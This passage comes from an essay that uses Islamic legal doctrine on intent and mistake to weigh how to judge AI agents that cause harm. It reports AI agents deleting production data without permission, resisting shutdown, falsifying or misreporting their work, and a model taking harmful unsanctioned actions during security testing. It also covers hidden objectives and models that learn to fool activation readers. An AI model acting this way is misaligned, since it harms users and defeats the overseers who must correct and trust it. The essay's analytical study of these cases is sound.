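Wright also retells a case that the historian Intisar Rabb uses to explain the maxim. People found a butcher standing over a murdered man with a bloody knife in his hand, and he confessed immediately. Just before his execution, another man ran up and said he was the killer. The caliph 'Ali freed both men. In an Egyptian case from 1861, doubt reduced the penalty instead of removing it. Witnesses had seen marks of a severe beating on a dead woman's body, but her husband said an illness had killed her. The court made him pay reduced blood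 money. Wright thinks the court used the doubt about the exact cause of death to avoid a harsher penalty.

The maxim did not apply equally in every kind of case. Ibn 'Abidin let judges use circumstantial evidence and written testimony in cases of retaliation but not for the fixed punishments. Wright suggests this was because murder is a more immediate threat to public security.

The standard of proof might vary with how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a judge considers punishing an innocent man to be *W* times as bad as sparing a guilty one. He should then punish only if the chance of guilt is above *W* / (*W* + 1). If *W* is 99, he needs to be more than 99% sure. If sparing a murderer is likely to start a blood feud, *W* is smaller and the standard falls. Classical jurists did not calculate this way, and al-Kasani seems to require the absence of doubt rather than a high probability.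 But the formula helps with AI agents because the possible responses differ so much. A company that thinks suspending a harmless agent is only a quarter as bad as leaving a dangerous one running should suspend it if the chance of danger is above 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. The same evidence would be far too weak to convict an engineer of releasing an agent that she knew to be destructive.

### Tracing a sum

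A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, which change from layer to layer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how activations led to particular answers. They built a simplified stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, made of parts that respond to recognisable concepts, and mapped which parts influenced which.

When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one. During training, it had presumably learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations and to do arithmetic in some other way. So a model can give a sincere-sounding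 but wrong account of its method, even about something as harmless as a sum.

The researchers checked such maps by altering the model's activity. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with California, it answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the Texas step was real. However, the stand-in only approximates the model, and the researchers got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of their prompts.

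### Finding a planted objective

Unlike the answer to a sum, an ordinary model's aim is not known for certain, so researchers plant an aim in a model and see whether other people can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed automated graders would reward, including things that only fictional graders liked, such as putting chocolate in recipes. They also trained it not to reveal this. Four teams then investigated without knowing what the objective was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

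Access to the training data contributed a lot to this success. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that in earlier experiments, tools for reading a model's internals helped investigators mainly by leading them to the documents that taught the odd behaviour. An investigator may not have the training documents, or no particular document may be responsible.

The new method is meant to read the aim directly. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a short text, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the original. In a new game with a similar planted motive, an automated investigator using this method found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% when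 it had only other tools for reading internals. This is a large improvement, but the investigator still missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts, even though its search started from the premise that there was something to find.

Planted aims may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the readability of a planted trait depends strongly on how researchers trained it into the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that do well on planted behaviours will do equally well on those that arise by themselves. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a test model should reliably show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and show no unrealistic giveaways in its text or activations. It lists the 2025 audit as measuring only how often the planted behaviour appeared. If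 the training left an unnaturally strong trace, the winning teams had an easier job than investigators of a real incident would.

### Beliefs that a model does not write down

Anthropic has also used the text-based method on models without a planted aim. In one test, Claude could take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files. It never wrote that it thought it was being tested, but the readings contained signs of that belief 16% of the time. The figure was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and under 1% in conversations with real users.

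This matters for the deleted records, because an agent that believes it is in a test may think that nothing it deletes is real. But there was no planted belief to check these percentages against. The low figure for real conversations suggests that the method doesn't find suspicion everywhere. Test scenarios tend to look artificial, though, so the readings might partly reflect how odd the text was rather than what the model believed about it. Anthropic's researchers say they look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by independent methods, because the readings sometimes include plainly false details. One reading included a reference to a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) adds that the training doesn't directly reward readings for being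 faithful.

It can be very hard to establish what an agent believed during a real incident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed the scenario was fictional. AISI and Anthropic investigated further and published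 their findings in October, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they still disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The reason might be better training or the newer models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

### Why a pattern is still a sign

Suppose engineers find that a pattern in the agent's activations just before the deletion is one that usually appears when a model is dealing with live data. The pattern is evidence of the agent's intention, roughly as using a sword is evidence of an intention to kill, but it is not the intention itself.

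The agent had just read a folder of customer orders, so its activations would contain information about orders even if it then took them for realistic test data. The pattern might also represent the belief that the data was live, even if that belief never influenced the deletion. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a pattern researchers can read easily may have no causal connection to what the model does. Even a belief that did influence the deletion would only be knowledge in al-Ghazali's sense, which is not yet the will to destroy anything.

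The reading also depends on the method used. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a way to read concepts from a model's middle layers by averaging over many positions in the text. Some of those positions turned out to be very noisy, and grouping the activations and discarding the groups that gave poor readings made the method more reliable. An engineer who used the older version could therefore have read something different from the same activations.

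Altering a pattern gives better evidence than reading it, because it shows whether the pattern can affect behaviour. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied a pattern in a small model that represents whether a user wants recognition or feedback. When the pattern was left unaltered, the model respected a wish for recognition in 65% of cases. This rose to 82% when the researchers strengthened the pattern for recognition, and to 98% when they strengthened it more. Strengthening it beyond that made the output incoherent. The pattern concerned the user's intention, not the model's own, but an investigator could test for a model's aims in the same way.

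Altering a readable pattern doesn't always change a model's behaviour in this way. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, researchers used the activations from an agent's last few words of reasoning to predict how settled its next action was. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction from length alone. But when they altered the activations to push the agent towards a particular action, they succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random push. The activations may still have influenced the action, since the researchers altered only certain layers and directions and had no push already known to work.

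An alteration that produces the expected behaviour can also mislead. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that such an alteration need not recreate a state that the model ever enters naturally. Inducing a behaviour this way therefore doesn't show why the model behaved that way on an earlier occasion.

In the deleted-records case, engineers could restore the agent to the moment before the deletion and strengthen its internal pattern for live data. If the agent now leaves the folder alone, it probably didn't believe the records were live originally, because that belief would have stopped it. If it still deletes them, it seems not to care whether they are live. This test is somewhat cleaner than labeling the folder, although strengthening the pattern could also make the agent more careful.

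Engineers learn less from weakening the pattern. An agent that knew the records were live and didn't care would still delete them if that knowledge were removed. Engineers who expected every real belief to affect what the agent does would wrongly conclude that it never knew.

### Does a model have a right to a private heart?

Much of the case against judges looking into people's hearts doesn't apply to a model. The argument that judges must not anticipate God's reckoning doesn't protect an AI, which on the majority view is not accountable and so faces no reckoning. Privacy also protects people from rulers who would punish them for their thoughts, and most people would be frightened to live under such rulers. It isn't clear that a model could be harmed in a comparable way. Someone who thinks models may have minds should be less confident that these protections don't apply to them, and jurists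 seem not to have considered the question.

Reading a model's activations can still compromise its users' privacy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their readings of activations can reveal traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the model can infer from the conversation. An investigator who reads an agent's activations from a day of customer service will therefore learn things about the customers, including things they never stated.

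Punishing a model for what the readings contain also carries a practical risk. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that if developers reward a model for activations that look harmless when decoded, it may learn to produce activations that satisfy the reader. Investigators could then trust those activations no more than Usama trusted his opponent's profession of faith. Activations are useful evidence largely because the model has not been rewarded for making them look good.

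So it seems reasonable to examine a model's internals after it has caused harm, but to be much more reluctant to train on the findings.

### Readings that only the developer can make

Access to a model's internals is likely to matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less informative for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

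At present, outsiders often have to rely on the text a model produces. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and that METR's 91-page report doesn't mention activations or interpretability. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the ones it evaluated. The investigators could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. In fairness to OpenAI, Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting as agents in complex environments.

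A developer that examines its own model's internals and announces that the model made an honest mistake is like the judge who rules on what he alone saw. The developer may well be right, but it has a financial interest in the answer. Outside scrutiny can also expose honest errors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic noticed only while assembling material for METR that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Its agreement with METR covers access to transcripts and employees, initially for eight weeks.

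A second reading also adds more if its errors are independent of the first one's. In the earlier example of 1,000 wrongful deletions, 100 were knowing and 900 were mistaken. If a method finds the belief that the records were live in 60 of the knowing cases and, wrongly, in 45 of the mistaken ones, a positive reading means a 57% chance that the agent knew. If a second method with the same error rates but unrelated errors agrees, the chance rises to 94%. But if both methods respond to the word "orders" in the folder, they will be wrong about the same cases, and the chance could stay at 57%. A developer that runs two of its own tools may not notice that they share errors.

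An outside team could test the developer's methods on models with planted beliefs that only the team knows about, so that the error rates don't depend only on the developer's own estimate. The team would also need the exact model that caused the damage, along with the instructions and files that model was working with. If the developer retires or retrains the model before anyone else has examined it, the team will have little beyond the transcripts and the developer's own account.

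## How to tell a mistake from a wrong purpose

A developer who has the logs, the agent's explanation and a reading of its internals still has to decide what to do about the agent. A mistake needs a different fix from a deliberate deletion. Muslim jurists needed a similar distinction to decide whether a killer should be executed, and they identified several ways a person can do harm without intending it.

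### Kinds of mistake

*Murder*, an entry based on Hughes's *Dictionary of Islam*, calls a slip an error in the act and a false belief about the target an error in intention. Muslims made an error in intention at the battle of Uhud in 625, when they killed al-Yaman, an old man on their own side, because they took him for an enemy. His son Hudhayfa asked God to forgive them. According to early biographies, the Prophet offered Hudhayfa the blood money, and he gave it away as charity.

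| Kind of mistake | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in the act | An arrow misses the game and hits a man | Blood money and expiation |
| False belief about the target | An archer takes a man for game | Blood money and expiation |
| No control over the act | A sleeper rolls onto someone and kills him | Blood money and expiation, for the Hanafis |
| Forgetting | A man eats lunch because he forgot that he was fasting | The fast still counts, though the Malikis make him repeat the day |
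| Honest error of a qualified jurist | A judge does his best and rules wrongly | One reward from God instead of two |

Shi'i law can treat a false belief more severely than a slip. WikiShia's *Semi-intentional Murder* gives a bullet meant for an animal that hits a person as an example of pure mistake. But Article 291 of Iran's penal code classes shooting a person mistaken for an animal as quasi-deliberate. In the quasi-deliberate case, Shi'i law makes the killer pay the blood money from his own property, whereas the Hanafis spread it over his solidarity group in both cases. The Iranian rule makes some sense, because a man who misjudges his target could have looked again before firing.

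This matters for AI agents because they probably misjudge more often than they slip. An agent slips if it chooses the folder "orders_test" but types "orders_live". Usually, though, the agent's command matches its choice, and any mistake lies in the belief behind that choice.

### What the pardon covers

In one report, the Prophet tells his followers that God has pardoned them for mistakes, forgetfulness and what others force them to do. Scholars of hadith have disputed its chain of transmission, but jurists cite it very often. Qur'an 33:5 supports the part about mistakes. The verse tells believers to call adopted sons after their real fathers, and adds that they are not to blame for getting this wrong, only for what their hearts intend.

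Neither text cancels a debt. Toft explains why with al-Qarafi's distinction between rules of obligation and objective rules. A rule of obligation tells an accountable person what he must or must not do, so it applies only if he can know it and obey it. An objective rule attaches a result to a cause, whether or not anyone is to blame. For example, a man inherits from a relative he has never heard of. The duty to pay for a jar broken by accident also follows from an objective rule.

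Al-Qarafi made an exception for the most serious penalties. A man who drinks wine thinking it is vinegar escapes the fixed punishment, and so does one who sleeps with a woman he mistakes for his wife. Al-Qarafi reasoned that a merciful lawgiver does not punish someone who never meant to do wrong. So someone who kills by mistake can escape execution, though his family may still have to pay compensation.

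### Why a mistaken killer must atone

Besides blood money, Qur'an 4:92 requires a mistaken killer to free a believing slave or, if he cannot, fast for two consecutive months. The next verse threatens the deliberate killer with Hell and mentions no such expiation (*kaffara*). Expiation isn't an extra payment to the family, because 4:92 requires it even when the victim was a believer from an enemy people, a case where it requires no blood money.

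It seems odd to make someone atone for an act that God has pardoned. Hanafis usually answer that the mistaken killer is free of the sin of killing but took too little care before doing something dangerous. That fits a hunter who fires at a rustling bush, but it fits someone who kills in his sleep badly, since he bears no moral responsibility for what his body did, as Toft notes. Some Hanafis replied that he should have been more careful about where he lay down, but they seem to have come up with that reason to justify a rule they already had.

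Others compare freeing a slave to giving life, in return for the life the killer took. But then it is hard to see how two months of fasting could replace freeing a slave.

Expiation looks more like something a decent person owes for having killed, even unintentionally, than like a punishment. If it measured guilt, the deliberate killer would owe the most. Yet Toft reports that the Hanafis do not let him offer it, because his act is too grave to expiate, though al-Shafi'i required it of him as well. The man whose well kills a passer-by pays blood money but makes no expiation, since he answers to God for obstructing the road and not for the death.

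According to *Murder*, someone who kills by mistake also cannot inherit from the victim, so a killer cannot gain an inheritance by pleading mistake. This presumably discourages people from disguising murders as accidents.

### The jurist and the physician

According to another saying of the Prophet, a judge who does his best earns two rewards if he reaches the right answer and one if he gets it wrong. Jurists extended this to any qualified scholar who works out a ruling. The reward is for effort, and it depends on the scholar being competent and having actually looked into the matter. A judge who rules in ignorance may mean well and may even be right quite often, but in a different saying the Prophet puts him in Hell, along with the judge who knows the truth and rules against it.

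A matching rule applies in medicine. The Prophet said that anyone who practises medicine without being known for it is liable. Wanting the patient to recover does not excuse the practitioner. Ibn al-Qayyim distinguishes several cases in his book on the Prophet's medicine. A competent physician who treats a patient properly and with permission owes nothing if the patient dies. If his hand slips and he injures a healthy part of the body, he has not sinned, but compensation is due. An ignorant physician must pay unless the patient knew he was ignorant and let him go ahead.

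In Shi'i law, a death from medical treatment normally counts as quasi-deliberate, so the doctor pays compensation. But WikiShia describes a widely held opinion that the doctor owes nothing if he was not negligent and the patient or guardian accepted a disclaimer beforehand.

Applying these rules to AI agents is a modern analogy, but it is useful because agents often do damage while trying to help. A good aim excuses an agent's error only if somebody had grounds for thinking it could do the job and it made a real effort to get the facts right. Whether there were such grounds is a question for the people who deployed it. A provider's terms of service are a bit like the doctor's disclaimer, and on the Shi'i opinion they would not cover negligence.

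### A forgotten instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw go through her email. According to Willison, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked well in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation (replace earlier text with a shorter summary), which dropped her instruction. The agent began deleting emails. Goldman (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox and that Yue had to run to her computer to stop it.

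If Yue's explanation is right, this incident is closer to forgetting than any other well-known one. An instruction no longer in the model's context cannot affect what the model does next, so it would be wrong to treat the first deletions as defiance.

The later deletions are harder to excuse. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and twice more told the agent to stop in the next two minutes, but it kept running commands. A man who forgets that he is fasting has an excuse only until someone reminds him. Whether the agent lost its excuse depends on whether her messages reached the model between commands. If the software held them back until the agent had finished a batch, the model did not see them in time. If the model read them and then issued another deletion, forgetting does not explain its behaviour. Timestamps in the log should settle which of these happened.

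Yue called the episode a rookie mistake, meaning her own. The physician rule supports her, since the agent had been shown to work only on a small inbox. The fix for forgetting is to keep standing instructions outside the text that the software compacts, and to block deletions until the user confirms them. Retraining the model would make sense only if it had read the messages and carried on.

### The Replit database

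In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was nine days into an experiment with an AI coding agent from the company Replit when he found that it had deleted a live company database. He had declared a code and action freeze, so the agent should not have changed anything. Tom's Hardware reports that when he asked whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during the freeze, the agent said it had and listed its failings. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes the agent as calling the deletion "a catastrophic error in judgment" and a violation of Lemkin's trust and instructions.

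The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database to an earlier state. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known the recovery options. According to NDTV (2025), Lemkin also alleged that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports.

The confession is weak evidence that the agent knowingly broke the freeze, because Lemkin's question already contained the whole accusation and the agent had only to agree. The agent may have lost track of the freeze, or it may have thought it was working on a development copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, made the second explanation more plausible when he described the incident as an agent "in development" that deleted production data. The agent may also have known about both the freeze and the live data and gone ahead. A false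 belief about the database would explain the damage but not excuse the breach, because the freeze covered every database.

The best evidence would be what the agent wrote just before the deletion. If it mentioned the freeze, the agent probably hadn't forgotten it, and the name it used for the database might show which copy it thought it was changing. Similarly, if the agent had recently read a page explaining how to restore the database, ignorance would be a poor excuse for its false claim about recovery.

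Replit made three changes without waiting for a verdict, according to Fortune: automatic separation of development and production databases, better ways to restore data, and a planning-only mode in which users can work with the agent without risking live code. These were sensible because they reduce the damage regardless of what the agent knew. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. These loosely resemble blood money and expiation, since a refund compensates for the customer's loss and an investigation addresses the carelessness behind it.

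### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The fullest public account of a similar deletion is Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent's rules prohibited it from running destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them.

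The agent hit a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed deletions. One command took nine seconds to remove the production database and the backups stored with it.

When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It said it had not checked whether other environments shared the volume, read Railway's documentation or asked first. On Saturday morning the rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the missing data (Tom's Hardware, 2026),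 so the lasting damage was mostly lost time and trust.

Parts of the agent's confession are easy to check. Engineers can use the logs to confirm that it searched for a token, that nobody asked it to delete anything and that it did not open the documentation. Its claim to have guessed is harder to check because it describes a belief. The claim is plausible, and it fits what Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says agents often misunderstand the difference between staging and production. Engineers could test the agent's claim by running the task again with a note in the documentation that both environments share the volume. If the agent then left the volume alone, it had probably been mistaken about what it was deleting.

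So destroying the production data fits the class of a false belief about the target, but the deletion as a whole does not, because the agent meant to delete a volume that it had no permission to delete. Similarly, a houseguest might knock down his host's shed because he thinks it is empty, and destroy the harvest inside. He would be wrong about the harvest, but he would still have meant to knock down the shed without permission. Quasi-deliberate killing, in which a man means to strike but not to kill, is a closer parallel than simple mistake.

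The guess also falls short of the effort that excuses a jurist. Suppose the agent was 95% sure that the deletion would affect only staging, that losing the production data would cost $100,000, and that reading the documentation would cost $1 and reveal any error. Guessing then has an expected cost of 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000, so the agent should have checked before acting, even if its belief was sincere. Checking is worthwhile unless the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 100,000.

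Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice clear. Both have an interest in the answer, since Crane had already contacted lawyers. Either way, the agent had far more authority than its task required, and narrower permissions are the obvious remedy. Railway has since made deletions reversible for 48 hours.

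The model's search for a token is a single incident, so it can't show whether the model tends to look for access that nobody gave it. If the model did so across many tasks, clearer documentation would not be enough, and the developer would have to retrain it.

### Unclear instructions or a wrong purpose

In 2025 researchers argued over whether a more alarming behaviour, models preventing their own shutdown, was only a misunderstanding. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models simple mathematics problems and told them they might be shut down before they finished. In an early test, OpenAI's o3 model prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, although Palisade had instructed it to allow one. Many people took this as a sign that the model wanted to survive.

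Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected a simpler cause, ambiguous instructions, and tested it in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority even if the problems were unfinished, the models stopped resisting.

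This result fits two explanations. The models may have misunderstood what the user wanted, in which case the right response is to write clearer instructions. Or they may have understood the instructions but preferred finishing the task to obeying people, and given way only when people insisted.

Palisade's researchers then tried more models and more wordings. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that clear and emphatic instructions reduced resistance, but several models still sometimes resisted when explicitly told not to, one of them in as many as 97% of runs. The models were also less likely to comply when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules. A model only trying to work out which instruction had priority should have given an instruction in the system prompt more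 weight.

Whether the resistance is a mistake or a wrong purpose therefore probably differs from model to model. If one plain sentence ends the resistance, "mistake" is a fair description. If the resistance continues after that sentence, the developer should retrain the model and keep it away from work in which people may need to stop it. A model that is only confused can still be dangerous, since users give unclear instructions every day. All of these models are now old, so the figures are a better guide to the method than to current behaviour.

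### A model withheld before any harm

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as describing high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model carried on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes misreported what it had or had not done, and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Kanchwala (2026), in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, adds that it did worse than the previous model both at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting its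 actions. By contrast, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra did not require proof that it had injured a customer. This is compatible with the principle that God forgives what people's hearts whisper as long as they do not act on it, because withholding a model is a restraint, not a punishment. Article 964 of the Majalla allows a court to bar an ignorant physician from practising, and Article 26 uses the same example to illustrate accepting harm to one person to protect the public. The physician keeps control of his property and loses only the opportunity to treat people. Withholding a model is a similar measure, and easier to justify, because it takes away nothing that anyone has shown the model to value.

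The reported results don't establish why the model behaved as it did. A false report could be a lie, or the model could have lost track of what it had done. The direction of the errors would help to tell which. Suppose testers collect 100 false reports. If the model had lost track, it should sometimes leave out work it had completed, and perhaps 50 or 60 of the reports would make it look better than it deserved. If 95 do, a tendency to mislead is more likely, although training that rewarded cheerful summaries could produce the same pattern without any aim to deceive. A model that exceeds its scope only when the limits are vague needs clearer limits, but it needs retraining if it does so when they are plain.

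The rates were enough reason for OpenAI to withhold the model, but it had to answer these questions before it could fix the problem in a later model.

### A wrong aim, carried out correctly

The jurists based their classes on the assumption that a mistake comes between a person's purpose and the result. But training can put the mistake into an agent's purpose itself. Suppose a developer trains an agent by giving it one point for every gigabyte it frees, but forgets to subtract points for lost data. The agent opens the customer folder, correctly concludes that the records are live, and deletes them for the points. Its command works as planned, and the agent has no false belief and has forgotten nothing.

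The agent acted deliberately, judged by its own aim. But nobody wanted an agent with that aim, and the agent did not choose it. The error is the developer's, and the jurists' classes do fit developers. A developer who typed a wrong number into the scoring formula made a slip. A developer who believed that freed space was a good measure of helpfulness made a mistake about the target. A developer who trained an agent to work on live records without knowing how such training can go wrong resembles the unqualified physician.

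Clearer instructions may not help with an agent that has a wrong purpose, because it understood the old ones. Narrower permissions limit the damage but don't change the purpose. Only retraining with a better score addresses the cause, and the developer then has to check that the new score hasn't given the agent another wrong purpose.

Jurists also considered people whose purpose was itself a mistake. Some rebels took up arms because they sincerely misread God's law, and if their reading was arguable, most jurists did not make them pay for what they destroyed in battle. The caliph 'Ali sent the scholar Ibn 'Abbas to reason with one such group, the Kharijites, and many of them reportedly gave up the fight. An engineer can similarly try to correct an agent by adding an argument to its instructions, but even if that works, the next copy of the model starts with the same training and without the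 added argument.
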